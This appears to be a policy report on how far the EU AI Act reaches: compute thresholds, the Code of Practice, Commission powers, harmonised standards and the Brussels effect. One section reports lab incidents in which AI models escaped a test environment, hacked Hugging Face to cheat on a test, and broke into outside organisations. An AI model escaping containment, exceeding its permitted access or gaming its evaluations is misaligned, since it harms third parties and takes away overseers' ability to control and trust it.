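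DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The published figures for Meituan's LongCat give 1.008 × 10^25, barely above it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, according to PPC Land, so Meituan could in good faith arrive at a number on either side. The new US rule on rented chips applies above 760 H100s. A developer with that many would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, assuming the chips run at 40% of their top speed. The US threshold can therefore affect developers far too small to face the EU's strictest duties.

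Most European companies that adapt a foreign model don't take over these duties. A company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For example, if a Spanish firm uses a small amount of computing to adapt a Chinese model to legal Spanish, the Chinese developer is still responsible for the model.

### The Code of Practice

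The Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of it. Independent experts submitted the Code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter promises, among other things, to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it.

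About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI accepted all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was on that first list.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have to meet the Act's requirements. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while Meta has to show this by other means and persuade the Commission that they are adequate, as does xAI on copyright and transparency. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Once there is a harmonised standard, it will give companies firmer protection than the Code, because following it creates a legal presumption of compliance.

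For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. The European Commission says models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That later deadline applies to older models such as DeepSeek's V3.

### What the Commission can do, and with how many people

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them solely for refusing (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or hire independent experts to do so.

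When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that developers can't see which tests the evaluators run.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the provider to reduce it. *Article 93* also lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight points to a breach. These powers work best on models that run on the developer's own servers. A company can take down an open-weight model but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

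The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum would be €15 million, more than a third of its turnover.

Few people are available to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 staff just before enforcement began. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Pisonero Hernández had earlier put the Office's total at 140, with 40 working on AI safety. These counts may overlap, so they can't simply be added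 together.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in the autumn of 2026 to warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. For example, the computing threshold depends on how many operations a training run took, which an outsider can't easily check. A few dozen officials can send questions to every major developer but will struggle to verify many of the answers.

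### The first enforcement case

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to Stan, they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later.

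The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, all recipients had to answer questions about general-purpose models, and providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose company represents such providers, says supervision had been very cooperative until then.

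On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether those models ran in environments they could not escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The experts warned that leading laboratories had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

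Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

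On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission can investigate without them, but they are how it imposes fines. It would first have to set out preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond, so any fine is probably months away.

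### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2 of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw a model escaping during it. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny.

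The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The exclusion has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which looks more promising for the Commission. However, the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test a model on Hugging Face's servers.

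*Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use. *Recital 114* likewise calls for testing before release and measures throughout a model's life. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise during training.

Both provisions make sense if the Commission can't supervise the test itself but can later ask whether the developer managed the risks of building a model it went on to sell. An escape in July would then be evidence of how well the developer managed those risks. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading fits the text better than the official's does, but it wouldn't cover a model the developer never released.

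The exclusion also depends on whether the models were already on sale in Europe, because it covers only tests done before release. Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market, but Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models the company's flagship, which suggests it may already have been on sale there. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a new version, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the two versions were the same model.

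The companies can also argue that the Commission may not fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the provision on fines took effect. Their duties began in August 2025, but both companies had disclosed the break-ins before fines were available. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that their precautions were still inadequate after 2 August 2026, or that their replies were incomplete.

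The exclusion doesn't make hacking lawful, since researchers must still obey other EU laws. American law may also apply. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October.

### Models that nobody sells in Europe

Leading laboratories keep some models for their own use, and the AI Act may cover these too. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If a Californian laboratory used its strongest model only to screen the questions that Europeans put to its public chatbot, that model could fall under the Act even though no European customer could use it directly.

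A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which suggests that the duties apply even to models used only internally. But the recital's next sentence excludes models used solely for research and development before release. Neither the recital nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

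A model can also reach Europe inside someone else's product. If an Australian company builds an American model into an app and sells the app in Italy, the Commission normally treats the American developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Australian company takes on the provider's duties instead.

It is much harder to see how the Act would apply if a model's only contact with Europe was an attack on a server in Paris. Article 2 has no clause for harm that a foreign model causes in the EU. Its clause on output covers systems rather than models, and the victim of a break-in doesn't "use" the output in any normal sense. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no European sales.

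### Military and national security uses

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. An American firm that sells a targeting system only to the Polish army has no duties under the Act, but if it adapts the system to help a private port operator spot intruders, that use is covered.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that offers its model to the European public therefore keeps its ordinary duties even if an army also uses it. A system based on that model and used only by the army would still be exempt.

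If a Chinese company offers the same model to European consumers and the Chinese military, the Commission can demand a summary of the model's training data but cannot regulate how the military uses it.

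## What part do technical standards play in the EU's reach?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A Korean company that wants to sell such software in Lyon needs more detail than that to test its product. The EU leaves the details to technical standards, documents that set out how to build, measure or manage something. The most important are harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request.

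### How "appropriate" becomes a test

Suppose the Korean company tests its software on 1,000 qualified applicants, 600 men and 400 women, and the software wrongly rejects 30 of the men and 40 of the women. It assesses 93% of the applicants correctly, but rejects 5% of the men and 10% of the women, so whether it counts as accurate depends on the measure. To test robustness, the company could add spelling mistakes to the same applications and run them again. If the wrong rejections rise from 70 to 140, the software is not robust to spelling mistakes.

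The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats statistical accuracy as only one possible measure. The standards bodies must write standards that require providers to choose their measures, declare the level they reach and check it reliably, but the request doesn't set a minimum level. Each standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act.

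The task of writing the AI Act's standards went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, and the national bodies collect public comments and vote. The Commission then checks the published standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it puts a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard has legal effect only from that point.

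Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system that follows such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof. An inspector who doubts the Korean software would have to show that it breaks the law even though it follows the standard. The company may use other methods, but must then prove that they are good enough.

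### The first standard to get through

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning a set of procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting their products. ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, had already published an international standard on a similar subject in 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained certificates for it.

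The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its overall objective and definition of risk differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes uncertainty about a company's own goals. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company that follows 42001 has to consider how its AI affects people, but it has considerable freedom to decide which effects to accept.

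JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). In the draft, "quality" meant complying with the law and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than satisfying customers, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2023 | 2026 |
| Written for | Organisations that develop or use AI | Providers of AI systems under the AI Act |
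| Main aim | Responsible management of AI | Compliance with the Act |
| Presumption of conformity | None | Yes, for Article 17 |

The public consultation on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. The national bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and a Commission decision in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's original request in May 2023.

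The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything" is an exaggeration. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so the Korean company could follow it fully and still not know whether a 10% rate of wrong rejections is acceptable.

### Why the other standards are late

The standards that deal more directly with the product were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. They include those on risk management, bias, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by then and was working on 35 more, but many of these are reports or cover side issues, such as the competence of AI ethicists.

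The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced that request with one that set a deadline of 31 August, barely ten weeks away. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat for EU governments, gives the deadline as August 2026. It attributes the delay to the novelty of the subject, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

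In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their worry is reasonable, since national bodies are more likely to vote against a text they had little part in writing.

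EU lawmakers gave everyone more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It cites the late standards as a reason for postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. This is a delay of 16 months.
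- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. This is a delay of a year.

The Commission had proposed making the start of the duties depend on when the standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if some standards are still missing.

A company that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption gives foreign suppliers a reason to launch early. It helps the maker of a medical scanner more than a software company that redesigns its product every few months.

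Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that neglects fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Before writing them, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay, according to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024).

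The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans for common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Writing its own rules would be quicker, but the Commission would need technical detail held mostly by the companies and experts already in JTC 21.

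### How a European standard travels

EN 18286 reaches beyond the EU because the members of CEN and CENELEC include the standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia. Members must adopt each European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its national body, BSI, presents EN 18286 as a reference point for companies that supply high-risk systems to the European market.

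European and global standards bodies can also share texts. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it whole. JTC 21 has worked this way on a standard for logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does. adamleonsmith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that EN 18286 is "home-grown", while the logging draft carried an ISO/IEC number as well as a European one. The Commission's request allows such borrowing only if the international text is compatible with the Act.

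World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country that gets its preferred method into an ISO standard can therefore use the standard to challenge another country's rules. If the standard uses the EU's method, foreign companies that follow it may meet European requirements without intending to.

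Conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules before it goes on sale, gives companies a more immediate reason to use a standard. Most providers of Annex III systems can carry out this check themselves. But a company that sells facial recognition can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it has to pay a notified body, an independent organisation approved by an EU member state, to examine its system.

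Mutual recognition agreements can make outside checks easier. Two governments keep their own rules but accept each other's testing bodies, so a laboratory in Japan can certify that a product meets EU requirements. The EU has such agreements with several countries, including Japan, the United States and Australia. Article 39 of the AI Act allows them for AI, but the existing ones predate the Act and cover goods such as radio equipment.

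A buyer can also impose a standard by contract. A hospital in Brazil could require companies bidding to supply diagnostic software to follow EN 18286, even if Brazilian law does not. European public authorities can also name standards in their tenders, though they must accept equivalent solutions. It is too early to know how many buyers will do this, because EN 18286 has had legal effect only since October.

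Contracts help explain why a company outside the EU may adopt a European standard when it would ignore a European law. An Indian firm that makes one component of a French company's hiring software may never deal with a European regulator, but the French company will ask it for records of how it tests its work. The standard also spares the firm from interpreting the Act itself. CMS notes that companies can build EN 18286 into the quality systems they already use for cars or medical devices. Once the Indian firm has changed its procedures for the French company, the Brussels effect can extend to its work for other customers, because keeping a separate set of procedures for them may cost more than it saves.

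Amazon and Microsoft obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates although no law required them to, which supports this explanation. But the certificates show only that companies will adopt procedures that reassure customers. Companies would be more reluctant to adopt a standard that made them redesign a profitable product, and they might well apply it only in Europe.

### Who writes the standards

JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said in a 2025 speech reported by CEN-CENELEC that the committee draws on more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries. Experts join through their national standards body, so an American company can take part by sending staff from a European subsidiary.

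In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission, however, cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two figures needn't conflict, because they cover different groups and the questionnaire included working groups. Neither figure measures who writes the most text. There is no comparable public count for Chinese firms.

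The members of ISO and IEC are countries rather than companies, and each has one vote. Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026. The American standards institute, ANSI, hosts its secretariat, and it first met in Beijing in 2018. China has a national committee that mirrors SC 42, run from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, Europe's standards liaison office in China.

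Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary-general, told China Daily that about 99% of ISO's technical committees include Chinese experts and that China leads around 10% of them. Some 5,000 Chinese experts take part in total. These figures cover all of ISO's work, from grain to robots, not just AI.

Chinese companies have been most prominent at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where governments are members and companies can submit proposals. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance technology there in the previous three years. Some developing countries adopt ITU standards as national policy, so a company whose cameras match the standard has an advantage in selling to them.

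China wants to lead in AI standards while balancing state control against innovation and competitiveness, according to *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, a 2024 brief from the French think tank Ifri. China's approach has since become more openly international. In July 2026 the government published a plan for AI cooperation that covers eight areas, including rules and standards, as Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports. The same day, a forum in Shanghai began work on "global guidelines" for AI in industrial robots and other machines, according to the Shanghai government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

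European standards bodies are willing to talk to their Chinese counterparts. Hallensleben spoke at the Shanghai forum and discussed possible cooperation with CESI on testing and methods, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). CESI also launched a partnership on trustworthy AI there with Microsoft China, the German testing company TÜV SÜD and others, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai*. These contacts could lead to shared test methods, which are easier to agree on than rights. However, Junhua Zhu of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs warns that national rivalry is fragmenting AI standards and could weaken ISO and IEC.

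### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

Setting a limit on how often hiring software may wrongly reject women is a political choice as well as a technical one. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate such choices and that the public can't see how they make them. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. Commenting on a draft can also cost money. DIN (2026) sold the draft of EN 18286 at prices starting from €149.80 while the German consultation was open.

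Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice partly support the critics. The court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission replies that this reasoning applies only to standards referenced in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The legal distinction is sound, but it means the public gets access only after the important choices have been made.

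The Commission points out that it issues the request for a standard, monitors the drafting and can reject the result. Parliament and the member states can also object after publication. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without a vote. But the Commission accepts that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. It also told the campaigners that it held no documents showing whom the experts work for. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether a committee is balanced.

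Groups outside industry have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, from toys to AI, and a large technology company can easily afford to send more people to more meetings.

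Another criticism is that standards do little about the most capable models. All ten areas in the Commission's request concern high-risk systems, so the safety duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on the Code of Practice. The Digital Omnibus confirmed that such codes give no presumption of conformity and removed the Commission's power to approve them by a binding act. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and its partners, in their autumn letter to EU leaders, called for full enforcement of the Code, with measures up to fines and removal from the market.

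There is a good argument for using a code here. The Code took under a year to write and its drafts were published free of charge, while the first harmonised standard took more than three years. The Commission also wants standards to reflect accepted good practice rather than experimental research, and testing whether a model will break out of its test environment is still largely research. A harmonised standard would also be voluntary, so Meta could decline to follow it, just as it declined to sign the Code.

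## Have other countries and companies adopted the EU's rules?

The EU can enforce the AI Act only against companies with some link to Europe. Its rules can still spread further if companies follow them everywhere or other governments copy them. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU exports its rules in this way without international institutions or other states' cooperation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that many countries imitated after 2018, was the model for the AI Act. EU policymakers meant the Act to be a blueprint for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*.

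Adoption has been modest so far. Several governments have borrowed the EU AI Act's categories, but few have adopted rules as strong, and it is hard to find a company that changed its products worldwide because of the Act.

### The theory

In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules so they can sell in Europe, then follow them elsewhere because one set of rules is simpler or cheaper than several, and no other government has to change its laws. In the de jure effect, foreign governments adopt EU-style rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, since a company that already follows the EU's rules has a reason to lobby for its rivals at home to face the same burden. Governments also copy EU laws because the texts are detailed and available in many languages, which saves a small ministry much of the drafting.

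Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

- **Market size:** companies cannot afford to stay out of the market.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the state has institutions able to write rules and enforce them.
- **Stringent standards:** the state wants strict rules, usually stricter than anyone else's.
- **Inelastic targets:** the rules apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
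- **Non-divisibility:** companies do better by following one standard everywhere than by keeping a looser version for other markets.

Bradford thinks the last condition, non-divisibility, is the most important, and she distinguishes three reasons for it. The reason is legal when a company can't split an act by country, as with a global merger. It is technical when engineers can't easily separate one market's data or product from another's, and economic when separate versions cost too much. Some companies also avoid offering a version with looser standards outside the EU because they don't want to tell other customers that Europeans deserve better.

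### How well AI fits the conditions

The EU's market is big enough to attract all the leading American laboratories, but a developer that gives its model away loses less by staying out. When Meta released the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU.

The EU's weakest point is its regulatory capacity, partly because the AI Office is small. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* also notes that member states have hardly begun to designate the bodies that should assess AI systems. It predicts that evaluators will fall back on methods from the countries where the systems were built, mainly the United States. They would then be using largely American tests to apply European law, which is nearly the reverse of a Brussels effect.

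The Act regulates AI models much more strictly than other countries' laws do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 countries that have no frontier developer and found that none of the 19 legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The Act is not yet stricter on high-risk uses such as hiring, because the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027, while South Korea's duties for similar uses have applied since January 2026.

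The Act's targets are fairly inelastic, meaning they can't easily avoid the rules by moving. An employer in Lyon will go on hiring in Lyon, and a laboratory gains nothing by moving from Paris to San Francisco, because the Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever they are made. But *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that demand has to be inelastic too. If compliance makes a product so much more expensive or worse that customers stop buying it, its maker has more reason to leave the EU or to sell a non-compliant version elsewhere.

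Non-divisibility, where a company sells one version worldwide instead of making a separate one for the EU, depends on which part of the product a rule affects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could meet an EU rule only by changing its training data. If a second training run for Europe cost $200 million and using the changed data everywhere cost $20 million in lost quality, the developer would train one model for the world. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change at this stage "early forking", because separate versions would diverge early in development. By contrast, the Act's ban on software that infers workers' emotions affects a feature that a supplier can quickly switch off for European customers and keep selling elsewhere.

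Most of the Act's duties for models lie between these cases, because they require documents and tests rather than a different model. Schwab and colleagues report Joel Christoph's argument that this makes AI easier to divide by market than data protection was. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork. But Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda (2025), who points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so adapting them for each market would be expensive.

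Christoph is probably right about documents, and Iradukunda about anything built in during training. But many safeguards are filters that run separately from the model, and a developer could turn those off by region. A developer is unlikely to turn off a filter against questions about bioweapons, but it would have wanted that filter outside Europe anyway, so the filter's use there can't be credited to the Act.

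### What researchers predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung, writing while the Act was still a proposal, thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of it, above all for large American companies selling high-risk systems such as medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They expected less of an effect for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets are more regional.

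Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because the duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. Companies may be preparing to meet them worldwide, but they have not needed to, and the delay has given them less reason to start early.

They rightly foresaw that lawmakers might add rules for what they called foundation models, which the 2021 proposal did not cover, and that these rules might influence developers abroad. Lawmakers did add them. They also saw a modest chance that companies required to label AI-generated content in Europe would label it elsewhere too. China has required such labels since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's transparency duties took effect, so a company that now labels its images everywhere may be doing so because of China's rules as much as the EU's.

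Their forecast for other governments has been less accurate. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act because China had imitated EU laws before. China has instead regulated AI one application at a time, and a California law is the closest thing in either country to the EU's rules for AI models.

They also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would not adopt stricter rules than the EU. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* uses the phrase differently, to mean the influence of American deregulation on a Europe afraid of falling behind. The prediction can be correct and still leave out the more important American influence, which was on the EU's willingness to apply its own law.

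A rival forecast from the same summer has been more accurate so far. Alex Engler expected the act to have global impact but only "a limited Brussels Effect" in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

### What companies have changed

UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation studied the public disclosures of almost 3,000 companies and found that, of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47% are headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). This is the figure most often quoted as evidence of a de facto effect.

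That share is less impressive as a number of companies. Only 13% of the sample claim to follow any formal AI governance framework, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, and 53% of those refer to the Act. For a sample of 2,973 the arithmetic is:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies

About 3% of the sample are therefore non-EU companies that cite the Act, and roughly 34 of them are American. Hajdari writes that they have no legal obligation to follow it, but being based outside the EU doesn't prove that. An American software company with customers in Germany may well have duties under Article 2. Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company has changed its products. Only 12.4% of all the companies have a policy that requires a human to review individual AI decisions.

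AI companies began publishing safety policies before the EU's Code of Practice required signatories with the most advanced models to have one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force and more than a year before the Code was finished. Meta published a framework in February 2025, after companies had promised such documents at a summit in Seoul, and then refused to sign the Code. The EU turned an existing industry practice into a legal expectation, which may make the policies harder to abandon.

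A better test is whether companies do something they would not have done voluntarily, such as publishing the summary of training content that the Act has required for new models since August 2025. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that some developers had published only a paragraph or two, "not even close" to what the law requires. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, but a rule that companies barely follow in Europe is unlikely to spread elsewhere.

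*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes how a laboratory's compliance team must choose between preparing documents for Europe alone and preparing a package that regulators elsewhere could also accept. Anthropic has partly moved towards separate packages. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework written for California's law.

Meanwhile, companies have repeatedly treated Europe as a separate market for products:

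| Company and product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Bard chatbot | May 2023 in most countries | July 2023 |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU-based developers |
| Apple, AI features on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI, Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

These delays provide little evidence about the effects of the AI Act itself. Google was dealing with Ireland's privacy regulator, Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment in general. All four products also appeared before the Act's duties for models began. The delays do show that companies can easily hold back a product by region. Most lasted only a few months, which suggests that the companies wanted the European market but did not want it to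 delay releases elsewhere.

Critics in the United States expect the costs to grow. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American companies, Europe's leading suppliers of AI, the most and could deter them from investing. If she is right, these costs would also give them a reason to follow the Act's rules only in Europe.

### Five foreign laws compared

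The de jure evidence is better because the texts are public. The table sets four laws and one bill beside the AI Act.

| | Risk tiers | Duties for models | Foreign providers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned, high, limited, minimal | Extra duties, presumed above 10^25 operations | Covered; model providers need a representative | 7% of turnover for banned uses, 3% for most other breaches |
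| South Korea | "High-impact" uses; no bans | From 10^26 operations, if two further tests are met | Covered; large ones need a representative | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Brazil (bill) | Banned and high | Yes, for general-purpose and generative AI | Covered if their systems are used in Brazil | 50 million reais per breach or 2% of revenue in Brazil |
| Vietnam | High, medium, low | Mainly regulates systems | Covered; a local contact for high-risk systems | Left to government decrees |
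| Kazakhstan | High, medium, low, with some bans | Mainly regulates systems | Covers activity in Kazakhstan | Small fixed sums |
| California (SB 53) | None for uses | Above 10^26 operations | Same duties as for American ones | $1 million per violation |

**South Korea** passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of high-impact uses, which includes hiring, lending, health care and public services, resembles the EU's, as does its requirement that large foreign companies appoint a representative. Korean lawmakers left out the EU's bans and heavy fines, and devoted much of the law to supporting the country's own AI industry. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

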